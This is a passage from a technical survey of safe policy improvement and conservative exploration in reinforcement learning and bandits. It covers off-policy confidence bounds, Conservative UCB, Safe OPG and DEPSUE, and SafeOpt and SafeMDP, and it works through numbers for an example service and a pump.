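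Knowing how the task works can reduce the amount of data needed by much more. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, consider tasks where the operator knows that several actions share unknown probabilities. On an icy grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same in every square. If 100 state-action pairs have 20 records each, none reaches the threshold of N = 200. If they all share one slip probability, their pooled count is 2,000, and the system is allowed to change its policy in all of them.

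A second technique rules out actions before using any data. It calculates the highest total reward an action could lead to if every random event went well, and the total the agent could guarantee from the same state even if every event went badly. If the action's best case is below that guaranteed total, no optimal policy uses it. This requires knowing which outcomes are possible and the reward for each, but not how likely they are.

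The team compared these techniques with SPIBB on five simulated tasks, with 1,024 repetitions each. Pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 on a grid and in a rock-paper-scissors game. Removing actions also reduced it by up to about a factor of 100, but had no effect on three of the five tasks. A more exact way of finding removable actions took six hours to check a single state-action pair.

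Pooling also made the worst runs worse in some tasks, because one wrong estimate then affects many decisions. Raising N from 200 to 1,000 reduced this effect in rock-paper-scissors, and pooling still saved data. Every observed loss stayed within the allowed ζ, but ζ was very loose, at about 2,895 in a taxi task. Engelen and colleagues note that users of SPIBB often set N by hand and calculate the permitted loss afterwards. An operator also has to be right about the shared structure, because pooling hides differences such as a floor that is more slippery near the door.

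### Releasing a policy only if a lower bound clears the floor

The operator can also test the finished policy on recorded data without changing the training. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) calls this *high-confidence off-policy evaluation*, which means computing a lower bound on a policy's value that is correct with a chosen level of confidence. Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh based a release procedure on such bounds in 2015.

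Their method starts from inverse propensity scoring, also called importance weighting, which averages w × reward over the records. As before, w is an action's probability under the new policy, π, divided by its probability under the logging policy, π_log. In a one-step task, the expected value of this average is

sum over actions of [ π_log(a) × π(a)/π_log(a) × r(a) ] = sum over actions of [ π(a) × r(a) ]

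where r(a) is the true average reward of action a. The logging probabilities cancel, and what remains is the value of the new policy. The first sum leaves out any action the logging policy never took, which is why the estimate needs full support.

The estimate still needs a margin for chance. Laroche and colleagues give the bound from the 2015 work, which extends an inequality by Maurer and Pontil. Without its provision for cutting off very large values, it becomes the *empirical Bernstein* bound:

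lower bound = estimate − √[ 2V · ln(2/δ) / n ] − 7b · ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)]

V is the variance of the weighted rewards in the records, b is the largest possible weighted reward, and n is the number of independent records.

Suppose the operator had decided to test the policy "B for everyone" before seeing the service's 10,000 records. Each of the 200 records of B has a weight of 1/0.02, or 50, and each record of A has a weight of 0. The estimate is 50 × 128 / 10,000 = 0.64, the same as B's recorded success rate. The weighted rewards are nearly all 0, with 128 values of 50, so their variance is about 31.6. With δ at 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.69, and

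lower bound = 0.64 − 0.153 − 0.043 ≈ 0.44

The policy fails the test because 0.44 is below the floor of 0.57. If B keeps succeeding 64% of the time and the service keeps giving it to 2% of requests, passing takes about 60,000 records, or six deployments.

A simpler calculation gives a tighter bound here. Because all requests are alike, the operator can ignore A's records and treat B's 128 successes in 200 trials as a plain proportion. This puts B's true rate above about 58% with 95% confidence, which is enough to clear the floor. The weighted bound is looser because it also covers cases where requests differ and the policy depends on them.

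The lower bound for C is zero however many records there are. C was never recorded, so every recorded action has a weight of 0 under a policy that always gives C. The estimate is therefore 0, and a success rate can't be lower. This bound is uninformative but safe as long as 0 is the worst possible score, so the method requires rewards that are never negative.

In a task with many steps, a run's weight is the product of its weights at each step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten actions, the run's weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the amount of data these methods need grows exponentially with the length of the task. In an experiment in *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020), the importance-weighted bound stayed near zero at every sample size. According to the paper, a tight bound of this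 kind can require ten million runs.

Stronger assumptions give tighter bounds. One such assumption is that values change only gradually between similar situations. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) also improves on the 2015 bound, but it assumes that the true value function belongs to a family the operator has chosen. *Bootstrapping with Models* resamples the records and fits a model to each sample. This needs far less data, but its confidence level is only approximate. If an assumption fails in a region with no records, the data may not show it.

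### Testing many candidates on the same records

Thomas's procedure, as Laroche and colleagues describe it, can return a mixture of the new policy and the baseline instead of accepting or rejecting the new policy as a whole. It trains the new policy on one part of the data, then mixes it with the baseline in 11 proportions, from all new to all baseline. It calculates a lower bound for each mixture on the remaining data and returns the mixture with the highest bound.

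For the service, the 11 candidate mixtures range from A for everyone to B for everyone, in steps of 10 percentage points. The operator can fix these candidates in advance, so all 10,000 records are available for testing. The last column corrects for testing all 11 candidates.

| Share of requests given B | Estimate | Lower bound, single test | Lower bound, 11 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 58.1% |
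| 10% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 57.3% |
| 20% | 60.8% | 56.8% | 55.4% |
| 100% | 64.0% | 44.4% | 37.3% |

The correction is necessary because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of tests, just as it does over successive deployments. With 11 candidates, each tested at a δ of 0.05, that chance can reach 55%. Picking the candidate with the best result also brings back the winner's curse, this time in the data meant to guard against it.

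The operator can restore the guarantee by dividing δ by the number of candidates, even if the tests are not independent. Nadjahi and colleagues divide δ in the same way among all state-action pairs. The number of records needed grows slowly with the number of candidates because δ appears inside a logarithm. Eleven candidates require about 1.7 times as many records as one, and 1,000 candidates require about 2.9 times as many.

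Dividing δ works if the operator fixes the list of candidates without looking at the test records. If a developer sees that a policy failed by two points, adjusts the training and tests again, the new policy depends on the test records, and dividing δ by the number of attempts may not be enough. A stricter routine sets a maximum number of attempts in advance, reports only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass. Each later candidate then depends on the test records only through the earlier failures, so dividing δ by the maximum still works.

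A deployment loop also allows a simpler solution. Each deployment produces records that no earlier policy could have used, so the operator can set some aside, test the next policy on them once, and then add them to the training data. This makes the test set smaller. With 5,000 records instead of 10,000, the single-test bound for B falls from 44% to about 34%.

Strict confidence levels can prevent the procedure from changing anything. Laroche's team found the empirical Bernstein bound too conservative on its grid and used a less cautious one that assumes averages follow a normal distribution. Even with that bound, the best compromise had a δ of 0.9, or only 10% confidence.

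### What pessimism costs over several deployments

Pessimism can leave the same gaps in the data round after round. Choosing the mixture with the highest lower bound selects A for everyone, since its lower bound of 58.1% is above 57.3%, so the next 10,000 records contain no data on B or C. Repeating the procedure gives the same result.

SPIBB avoids this for B, but only because the baseline already uses it. With N at 500, B keeps its 2% share and collects 200 records per deployment, so after three deployments it has 600 and the system may use it more. The relaxed version can remove B for good, because even if B's true success rate is 64%, it has about a 10% chance of looking worse than A after 200 trials. B's share would then drop to zero, and the system would collect no more records of B that could correct the mistake. Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that the relaxed version may be the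 wrong choice when a system learns over several batches, because continuing to try uncertain actions may be better.

It is uncertain how much a cautious policy loses through the data it fails to collect. The experiments by Laroche's, Nadjahi's, Scholl's and Engelen's teams all train once on a fixed dataset, so they measure the benefit of caution but not the effect of the uncollected data. The more recent evidence is indirect. Valdrighi's 2026 lending example proves that a lender who retrains only on approved applicants can move further from the right model, but the cause is missing outcomes rather than a deliberate penalty. In Dong's 2025 robot experiment, retraining only on successful attempts produced no improvement over three rounds. This method also keeps a policy close to its existing behavior, but it differs from the methods above.

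An operator can keep the safety test and still learn by releasing, among the policies that pass it, the one that uses B most often. In the table, that is the mixture with 10% B. The next 10,000 records will then include 1,000 uses of B. If B continues to succeed 64% of the time, that is enough for a mixture with 50% B to pass, and the batch after that is enough to pass B for everyone. This takes three batches of records, including the original one, compared with about ten if B stays at 2%. Each of the three tests has a 5% chance of error, so the operator would need to divide δ among the deployments as well.

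The same approach can't start with C. C's lower bound is zero in every round, so the estimate for any mixture containing C counts the requests C would handle as failures. A mixture with 5% C has an estimate of 57%, exactly at the floor, so any allowance for chance makes it fail the test. The 500 trials of C that the floor allows must therefore be justified by other evidence of A's true success rate.

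## Exploring while average performance stays above a floor

If A succeeds on 60% of the requests it answers, the service can give answer C to 5% of requests, or 500 per deployment, and still meet its 57% floor even if C never works. But the 60% is an estimate from 9,800 records, and the operator can be 95% confident only that A's true rate is above about 59.2%. At that rate, C's share falls to 3.7%, or 370 requests.

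Suppose the service gives C to 500 requests and C succeeds 70% of the time. The deployment then averages 60.5%, which is 350 more successes than the floor requires. Under a cumulative floor, those extra successes let the next deployment average as little as 53.5%. The table shows how many requests in that next deployment could go to D, a new answer with no records, if the rest get A.

| First deployment | Successes | Needed in the second | Largest share for D |
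|---|---|---|---|
| 500 get C, which succeeds 70% of the time | 6,050 | 5,350 | 10.8% |
| Everyone gets A | 6,000 | 5,400 | 10.0% |
| 500 get C, which never works | 5,700 | 5,700 | 5.0% |

The 50 extra successes from C add less than one percentage point to D's share. Replacing A with C allows a larger increase. C succeeded in 350 of 500 trials, so its success rate is above about 66.5% with 95% confidence. If C serves everyone who doesn't get D, D's share can rise to almost 20%.

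### Deciding before every request

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, turn this kind of budget into an algorithm. Their example is Zonlex, a fictional company that wants to test new content for its landing page but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, builds on a standard optimistic method that scores each action by an *upper confidence bound*, the highest average reward that the data make plausible. Conservative UCB adds a budget check:

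1. Compute a lower and an upper confidence bound on the average reward of every action.
2. Find the action with the highest upper bound.
3. Add up the lower bounds of all the actions taken so far and of this one. Subtract (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned over the same number of requests.
4. If the result is zero or more, take the action. Otherwise, take the baseline action.

For the service, α is 0.05. Each use of A adds 0.60 − 0.57 = 0.03 to the budget. The first use of C has a lower bound of zero, so it subtracts 0.57. It takes 19 uses of A to offset that, so C gets one use in 20, the same 5% share as before. Once C's lower bound reaches 50%, a further use subtracts only 0.07, and the algorithm recalculates the earlier uses at the new bound, which restores part of the budget. When the bound passes 57%, using C adds to the budget.

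Wu's team measures the price of this caution in regret. With n requests and K alternatives to the baseline, ordinary UCB has a regret of order √(nK), leaving out logarithmic factors. Conservative UCB adds a term of order

K / (α × baseline's average reward)

which barely grows as requests accumulate. A simpler method, BudgetFirst, uses only the baseline until it has saved enough to cover the worst losses that exploration could cause. In the worst case, this multiplies the regret by about 1/(α × baseline's average reward), or 33 for the service. With a million requests and two alternatives, and ignoring constants and logarithms, BudgetFirst would give A to roughly the first 47,000 requests, while Conservative UCB would add about 67 to the regret. The omitted factors are too large for either number to be a forecast, but BudgetFirst's disadvantage grows with the number of requests.

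Wu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can reduce the added term by more than a logarithmic factor, even if the floor applies only to the final total. In their simulations, though, a method that had to meet the floor only at the end had much lower regret, because it could explore early. The added regret also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is nearly the best action and most alternatives are clearly worse, a small α adds little regret, because falling back on the baseline loses almost nothing.

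The analysis assumes that each action's average reward stays the same. For rewards that may change in any way over time, Wu's team gives a similar method, but its extra lost reward grows with the square of 1/(α × baseline's average reward). For the service, the squared factor is about 1,100 instead of 33. The paper leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid the squaring.

Kazerouni and colleagues extended the approach to situations that differ from one another, assuming the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm takes the optimistic action only if the floor would hold under the worst weights consistent with the data. In simulations with 100 actions, its performance never fell below the floor. Without the check, the same method fell below the floor in many of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small.

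They also prove that the algorithm falls back on the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs. But if the baseline may already be the best policy, the proof supports only a limit that grows with 1/α², not the 1/α they state, because the proof's last step drops a factor. Halving α, the permitted loss, could therefore quadruple the number of fallbacks instead of doubling it.

### Why the first algorithms explored too little

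Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found that conservative bandit algorithms use the baseline for much longer than the floor requires. In one simulation, they gave Conservative UCB the true budget, which an operator would not know in practice. Its regret fell almost to the level of unrestricted UCB, so nearly all the extra regret had come from underestimating the budget.

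The underestimate occurs because the algorithm subtracts a separate allowance for chance from every action's record. Suppose ten answers have each succeeded in 35 of 50 trials. At 95% confidence, the ten separate allowances add up to about 53 successes. All ten answers are unlikely to have been lucky at once, so a single allowance on the pooled total of 350 successes is only about 17. Garcelon's team uses the pooled total. They also change what the algorithm does when the most promising action is too risky. It picks the most promising action that the budget can cover, instead of going straight to the baseline.

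The team generated 70 problems with ten actions each and reported the one where its method had the smallest advantage. Pooling reduced regret by 43%, the new selection rule by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. In a test based on real ratings of 40 jokes, where the system had to learn a new user's taste, regret was less than half that of Kazerouni's algorithm. The theoretical bound is of the same order as before and also grows with 1/α², so the evidence for these changes comes mainly from the experiments.

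Garcelon and colleagues also relax the floor. They require the total to meet it only at checkpoints, one every T requests, because a manager may check performance only every few days. An exploratory action is then acceptable if using the baseline until the next checkpoint would bring the total back above the floor. With a checkpoint every 10,000 requests, the service could give C to the first 500 requests and A to the other 9,500. With a check after every request, it would first have to build up a surplus above the floor.

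Caution adds less regret as checkpoints become rarer, and for a large enough T it adds nothing to the regret bound. The algorithm must be given the schedule, or at least the shortest gap between checkpoints. If a check could come at any moment, the total must always meet the floor. The theory also doesn't account for the fact that the earliest users may differ from later ones. Spreading the trials of C at random over the deployment gives more representative records than trying C on the first 500 requests.

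The floors above apply to the expected total reward, which the operator can only estimate. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) sets the floor on the reward actually received, which is closer to what a company sees in its accounts. Bad luck can break such a floor even when the system takes only the baseline action. If A fails on the first request, the success rate is zero. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that the baseline gives a known, constant reward, so its results fit a fixed fee better than a success rate.

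*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) sets a stricter rule, requiring the expected reward of every action to reach a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's. Good results from earlier actions can't make up for a later one that falls short, so the service couldn't give anyone C until other evidence put its success rate above 57%. Such evidence might come from records of similar answers, since the paper assumes that rewards depend linearly on an action's features.

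### Budgets in tasks with many steps

In a bandit problem, each use of the baseline adds to the budget immediately. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this may not hold when actions affect later states. Suppose an app has annoyed a user with too many prompts. Returning to the old schedule may not restore the old response rate for days, and the budget might keep shrinking in the meantime.

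The same paper warns against measuring the budget by each policy's long-run average. What a policy earns over t steps also depends on where it started and on luck, so an algorithm can meet a floor on long-run averages and still do badly over the period that matters. Allowing for luck would add slack of order √t, so the limit on the total would loosen over time. For answer A, chance commonly moves the total by about 49 successes over 10,000 requests and 490 over a million, though the second shift is only a tenth as large relative to the total.

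Tasks made up of separate runs avoid the first problem if each run starts afresh. Li and colleagues set a floor for every episode, so exploration can't draw on surplus performance from earlier episodes and has to fit within the gap between the baseline and the floor. An operator can keep it within that gap by deciding at random, before each run, whether to explore. If the baseline succeeds in 60% of runs and 5% of runs explore, every run has at least a 57% chance of success before the random choice is made, even if exploration always fails.

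### Mixing a cautious policy with an exploratory one

The algorithms above can change their behaviour after every request. In a loop of fixed policies, the operator has to decide on the amount of exploration before the deployment starts. Huang and colleagues propose a simple way to do this:

1. Use all the records to train a cautious policy with a pessimistic method, such as CQL or SPIBB.
2. Use the same records to train an exploratory policy with an optimistic method.
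3. At the start of each run, choose the exploratory policy with probability x and the cautious one otherwise, and keep to that choice for the whole run.
4. Record a batch of runs, then return to step 1.

Drawing only once per run matters. With x at 5%, one run in 20 follows the exploratory policy throughout. If the system drew again at every step, only one run in 160,000 would follow the exploratory policy for its first four steps. About 64% of 20-step runs would still contain at least one exploratory step, so many runs would be somewhat disrupted and few would reach anything new.

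Huang's team shows that mixing lowers performance by an amount proportional to x and increases the data needed in proportion to 1/x. The paper doesn't say how large x can be or test the method, but the limit follows from the averages. Let P be the cautious policy's average performance, E the exploratory policy's, and F the floor. The mixture meets the floor if

(1 − x) × P + x × E ≥ F

so, when E is below F,

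x ≤ (P − F) / (P − E)

| Case | P | E | F | Largest x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration might always fail | 60% | 0% | 57% | 5.0% |
| Earlier trials put E above 36% | 60% | 36% | 57% | 12.5% |
| Retraining has improved the cautious policy | 65% | 0% | 57% | 12.3% |
| The cautious policy barely clears the floor | 58% | 0% | 57% | 1.7% |

P and E should be lower bounds on the true averages, and the operator has to divide δ among the estimates behind them.

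The same formula applies to Huang's requirement that no version fall more than ε below the last, with F set to the last version's performance minus ε. Suppose the last version averaged 60% and ε is one percentage point. If retraining brings no improvement, only 1.7% of runs can explore. If the new cautious policy reaches 63%, the share rises to 6.3%. The requirement therefore allows the least exploration when performance has levelled off, which may be when the system most needs new data.

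Collecting N exploratory runs takes N/x runs in total, where x is the share of runs used for exploration. If the operator wants 2,000 trials of C, a 5% share requires 40,000 requests, or four deployments, and a 1% share requires 200,000, or 20 deployments. If C never works, the trials lose 1,200 successes with either share, but the smaller share spreads the loss over more deployments. If C succeeds 70% of the time, requests that get A during the trials are ten percentage points less likely to succeed than they would be with C. The resulting loss is about 3,800 successes with a 5% share and 19,800 with a 1% share.

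Diverse Exploration (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) deploys several different policies, each of which has to pass a safety test. This avoids putting some users under a policy of unknown quality, whereas the exploratory part of a mixture may perform far below the floor. In a larger service, one policy might vary the wording of messages and another their timing, so that together their records cover more than any one policy's would.

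However, each policy needs enough old data to pass the test, and no amount of old data raises C's lower bound above zero. Diverse Exploration therefore works best for actions that have some records but too few. For an action with no records, the operator still needs a budget based on the worst case.

### Spending the safety margin on new actions

Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, deal with services that keep adding items, such as new songs, that the logging policy could never recommend. Their first method, Safe OPG (safe off-policy policy gradient), builds the release test into training:

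1. Split the records into a training half and a test half.
2. Using the training half, adjust the policy to increase its predicted reward, with a small bonus for choosing at random. Add λ times a score for imitating recorded actions that earned a reward.
3. Using the test half, compute a high-confidence lower bound on the policy's performance.
4. If the bound is below the floor, increase λ, which makes the policy imitate more. If the bound is above the floor, reduce λ. Repeat from step 2.

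The second method, DEPSUE, applies this over several deployments under a cumulative floor. For deployment k, it requires

lower bound for the new policy + sum of the observed averages so far > k × F

Applying the floor to the average across deployments can allow a policy that tries answer C, which a one-off test can't. With 10,000 records of A, a policy that gives C to 5% of requests has a lower bound of about 55.7%, so it fails a 57% floor on its own. But if the first deployment gave everyone A and averaged 60%, the second policy needs a lower bound of only 54% to keep the average at 57%, so the same policy passes.

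Kiyohara's team first tested the methods in a simulator built from about one million film ratings. They used seven logging policies, ranging from worse than random to near-optimal, with 30 runs for each. Each logging policy could recommend 800 films, and another 200 were new. The floor was 95% of the logging policy's performance.

Without the safety test, performance fell below the floor in all 30 runs for each of the two best logging policies, because the reward model rated poor new films as highly as familiar ones. A version based on CQL fell below the floor mostly with bad logging policies, including in 17 and 19 of 30 runs for two of them. It was too confident about familiar films that were poor. Safe OPG never fell below the floor in 210 runs, but it rarely recommended a new film.

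Checking the finished policies wouldn't necessarily have caught these failures. With 50,000 fresh records, a check based on the reward model approved every policy that was worse than the logging policy. A check based on importance weighting, without a confidence bound, approved about 10% of the bad policies from the first training method and 32% of those from the CQL version, and it also rejected many good policies.

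Splitting the same total amount of data over five deployments helped most when the logging policy was bad. With the worst logging policy, average performance rose from 104% of the logging policy's to 125%, and new films made up more than a tenth of recommendations in 15 of 30 runs, up from 0. With the three best logging policies, performance over five deployments fell below the floor in 5 of 90 runs. The worst of these runs reached 93.6% of the logging policy's performance, compared with 68.4% for the worst run without a safety test.

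### When a fixed random share works better

The second experiment used Wiki10-31K, a collection of about 20,000 documents with subject labels. For each document, the system chose one label from 10,000 candidates, including 2,000 new ones. The documents were real, but the team simulated the rewards, with an 80% chance of success for a correct label and 20% for a wrong one. The experiment also included a simple rule that followed the logging policy 95% of the time and picked a new label at random the other 5%.

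In the table, "below floor" is the number of runs out of 30 that fell below the floor, performance is relative to the logging policy, and "new" is the share of decisions that used a new label. DEPSUE with one deployment is the same as Safe OPG.

| Method | Poor logging policy: below floor | Performance | New | Near-optimal logging policy: below floor | Performance | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
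| No safety test | 30 | 83.7% | 0.167 | 30 | 56.3% | 0.131 |
| CQL version | 30 | 84.3% | 0.284 | 30 | 59.2% | 0.301 |
| 5% random rule | 0 | 99.2% | 0.050 | 0 | 97.8% | 0.050 |
| DEPSUE, one deployment | 0 | 109.4% | 0.091 | 0 | 103.8% | 0.011 |
| DEPSUE, five deployments | 0 | 103.2% | 0.108 | 2 | 96.8% | 0.024 |

With the poor logging policy, DEPSUE did better than the random rule on both performance and exploration. Going from one deployment to five had only a modest benefit, raising the share of new labels from 0.091 to 0.108 while performance fell by about six percentage points.

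With the near-optimal logging policy, the random rule did better than five deployments of DEPSUE on all three measures. It used new labels about twice as often, performed slightly better and never broke the floor. Kiyohara and colleagues write that DEPSUE met the safety requirement perfectly in this experiment, but their results include the two violations.

The mixture formula helps explain the difference. When the logging policy is poor, retraining can produce a cautious policy that performs far above the floor, so the system can try new actions without falling below it. When the logging policy is near-optimal, retraining can improve it only a little. With a floor of 95%, a cautious policy that reaches 104% of the logging policy's performance could use new labels for at most 8.7% of decisions, and DEPSUE also has to verify that performance from noisy estimates. The random rule doesn't need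 these estimates, because it takes 95% of its decisions from the logging policy and so keeps 95% of the performance even if every new label fails.

An operator could combine the two approaches by testing a retrained policy that uses only familiar actions, then adding a random share of new ones. The lower bound from that test would serve as P in the mixture formula, and E would be zero. If the bound is no better than the logging policy's known performance, the operator can keep the logging policy and use the 5% rule. Kiyohara's experiments didn't include this combination.

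### Tuning on the test half

The lower bound in Safe OPG is valid only if the policy doesn't depend on the test half of the records. Kiyohara and colleagues state this condition and say their procedure meets it because they update the policy using only the training half. But step 4 uses the test half to set λ, which affects the next policy update. In the experiments, this happened 10,000 times per policy. If the test half happens to make risky policies look good, λ falls and training moves towards those policies. The stated confidence level therefore doesn't follow from the bound.

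The paper's convergence proof doesn't close this gap. The proof assumes that enough imitation on the training half will push the lower bound on the test half above the floor. Even then, its conclusion is about the estimated bound, and the policy's true performance could still be lower.

The practical effect of the reuse is uncertain, but it is probably much smaller than that of 10,000 independent attempts, because the test half influences the policy only through a single number, λ, and successive policies are very similar. Safe OPG had no violations in true performance, but on Wiki10-31K its policies averaged 104% to 110% of the logging policy's performance, far above the 95% floor, so a moderately overstated bound wouldn't have caused one. Thirty runs without a violation imply only that the violation rate is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. For two violations in 30 runs, the upper limit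 is about 20%.

Violations appeared mainly with five deployments, when DEPSUE was using up its margin. Reusing test data may have contributed, but each deployment also had only a fifth of the data, and the results don't separate these two possible causes.

To restore the guarantee, the operator can first train 20 policies using only the training half, each with a different fixed value of λ, and only then test them on the other half, from the most cautious to the least. The operator stops at the first failure and releases the last policy that passed, or keeps the baseline if none did. A policy below the floor can be released only if the first such policy in the list passes by mistake, which has a probability of at most δ. Testing in this order avoids having to divide δ by 20.

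DEPSUE needs one more correction because it adds up the observed averages of earlier deployments without allowing for chance. If a deployment of 10,000 requests has a true average of 60.5%, there is about a 5% chance that its observed average will be 61.3% or more. The next policy would then need a lower bound of 52.7% instead of 53.5%, and the total could end up 80 successes below the cumulative floor. A single allowance on the pooled total, like the one Garcelon and colleagues use, would prevent most such errors. At 95% confidence, this allowance would be about 160 successes after four deployments of 10,000 requests each.

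## Exploring where one mistake cannot be undone

A performance floor lets an operator offset bad results with good ones. This works when a failure affects only one request, but not when a single mistake destroys a machine or injures a patient. Suppose a cooling pump has ten settings, and the engine burns out if the pressure drops below 5 bar. Trying a setting that produces 3 bar ruins the engine, however high the average pressure is across all runs.

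Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, raise this objection to standard bandit algorithms, which accept low rewards now in return for higher ones later. If even one low reward is unacceptable, the system has to know that an action is safe before taking it. Harmless trials can't supply that knowledge in time, since ruling out a rare harm can take tens of thousands of them. The operator has to rely on assumptions instead:

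- *A safe seed.* The operator knows at least one safe action to start from.
- *Smoothness or a reliable model.* Similar actions have similar effects, or a model of the system predicts its behaviour with honest error bounds.
- *A way back.* In a task with many steps, the system can return from any new state to one it already knows is safe.

Answer C from the example service fails the second test because it resembles nothing in the records, and any harm it causes would affect a few users at random. The methods below suit dangers that come with a measurable warning, such as falling pressure, rising temperature or a steepening slope.

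### One step of safe-set expansion

SafeOpt, the algorithm from Sui's team, keeps a *safe set* of actions it has certified and enlarges the set by testing actions inside it. The team applied it to recommending films and to choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. A doctor can start with stimulation similar to a pattern known to be painless, then use the results to judge slightly different patterns.

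Suppose engineers know that the pump's pressure changes by at most 2 bar between neighbouring settings. This limit is the *Lipschitz constant*, L. Settings 3, 4 and 5 are already in the safe set, and the operator wants the setting with the highest pressure.

SafeOpt fits a *Gaussian process* to the measurements. This statistical model gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every setting, and the standard deviation is usually larger further from the measured settings. The lower and upper bounds are the estimate minus and plus √β standard deviations, where β controls how cautious the method is. Each step then works as follows:

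1. Certify a setting x′ if, for some x already in the safe set, lower bound of x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ 5.
2. List the certified settings that could be the best, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set.
3. List the *expanders*, the certified settings that could enlarge the set. For these, upper bound of x − L × distance from x to x′ ≥ 5 for some x′ outside the set.
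4. From both lists together, try the setting with the widest gap between its bounds.

Setting 5 has a lower bound of 8 bar, so setting 6 must have at least 6 bar, and step 1 certifies it before anyone has tried it. Setting 7 might be as low as 4 bar, so step 1 does not certify it. Step 1 uses setting 3 to certify setting 2 in the same way.

| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Could be the best? | Could certify | Gap |
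|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.1 | 8.0 | no | 1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 8.3 | no | nothing new | 0.3 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 9.2 | yes | nothing new | 0.8 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 11.0 | yes | 7, 8 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 12.5 | yes | 7, 8, 9 | 6.3 |

SafeOpt tries setting 6. If the result narrows the pressure bounds for that setting to between 9.2 and 10.4 bar, settings 7 and 8 join the safe set, because their pressures must be at least 7.2 and 5.2 bar respectively. If the bounds narrow to between 6.2 and 6.8 bar, even the upper bound is too low to certify setting 7, so SafeOpt stops expanding in that direction, although setting 7 may still be safe.

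Using both lists avoids the problems of using either one alone. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that a rule that only tries to expand the safe set keeps measuring its border long after this has stopped being useful. If the rule only looks for the best action, it may stop expanding the set too early, while the best action overall is still outside. StageOpt, a later method described in the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), expands the set first and then optimises in a separate stage.

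SafeOpt never removes a setting from the safe set, even if wear on the pump has made that setting unsafe. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) subtracts a further margin to account for how much the system may have changed.

### What the guarantee covers

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of SafeOpt's trials stay above the safety threshold, however many it runs. After enough trials, SafeOpt also finds an action within ε of the best one it can safely reach. Halving ε requires at least four times as many trials in the worst-case bound.

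Safe exploration may never reach the best safe action. If settings 7 and 8 are unsafe, SafeOpt will never discover that setting 10 is safe and better, because any bound high enough to certify 10 from below would also certify 7 and 8. *BOATS* (2024) warns of this problem when the safe region is in separate pieces and the starting set misses some of them.

The guarantee also applies only to the underlying value at each setting, not to every individual result. This makes no difference if the readings vary only because the gauge is imprecise. But if the pressure itself fluctuates, it can fall below 5 bar at a setting whose average is 5.5. An operator who knows the fluctuations never exceed 1 bar can raise the threshold to 6.

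The proof requires very wide bounds. It sets

β = 2B + 300 · γ · [ln(t/δ)]³

where B limits how irregular the true function can be, t is the number of the trial, and γ measures how much t trials could reveal. Even with B at zero and γ at only 1, the bounds for the tenth trial at 95% confidence are 211 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. SafeOpt would hardly ever certify anything new.

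Experiments therefore often use narrower bounds. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) fix β at 2, which gives bounds of about 1.4 standard deviations. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution, the true value lies below the lower bound about 8% of the time. Turchetta et al. acknowledge that this choice aims for safety at each step rather than over the whole process. Their results show that the method can work with these bounds, but the proof no longer applies.

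Engineers rarely know L exactly either. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) tunes a small drone's controller without using L, and certifies a setting whenever the Gaussian process's lower bound is above the threshold. The smoothness assumption is then part of the model, which must specify how quickly values can change with distance. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several safety limits, and proves that the safe set must grow after a finite number of trials unless growth is impossible.

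### Keeping a way back

Unlike the pump, which can switch from any setting to any other, a robot can't jump between places, and it may enter one that is harmless in itself but impossible to leave. HeartSteps has a milder version of this problem, because a participant who deletes the app after too many prompts can't receive a better schedule later.

Turchetta's team extended SafeOpt to such tasks with an algorithm called SafeMDP. A new state s can join the safe set S only if it meets all of these conditions:

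- *Safe:* for some s′ in S, lower bound of s′ − L × distance from s′ to s ≥ threshold.
- *Reachable:* an action in S leads to s.
- *Returnable:* a path through certified states leads from s back to S.

The system then travels along the shortest safe path to the most uncertain expander, takes a measurement and updates the set.

The team tested SafeMDP on a simulated Mars rover, using real terrain data for an area of 120 by 70 metres. Climbing a slope steeper than 30° could damage the rover, so the team set the limit at 25°. Because the limit applied only to climbing, the rover could drive down a 28° crater wall without exceeding it, then be trapped because every way out was too steep to climb. Each move down would pass the safety test, and only the return condition would keep the rover out of the crater.

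Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. A version with the return condition but no slope limit drove into the crater and attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also ended in an unsafe move. A version that measured the most uncertain safe move, without looking for expanders, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

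SafeMDP assumes that the operator knows exactly where each action leads, but a real rover's wheels may slip. If each move on a 20-step return path independently has a 99% chance of success, the whole path succeeds only 82% of the time. An operator who relies on a return path therefore has to check all of it, including what happens when one move fails.

### Certifying only what the task needs

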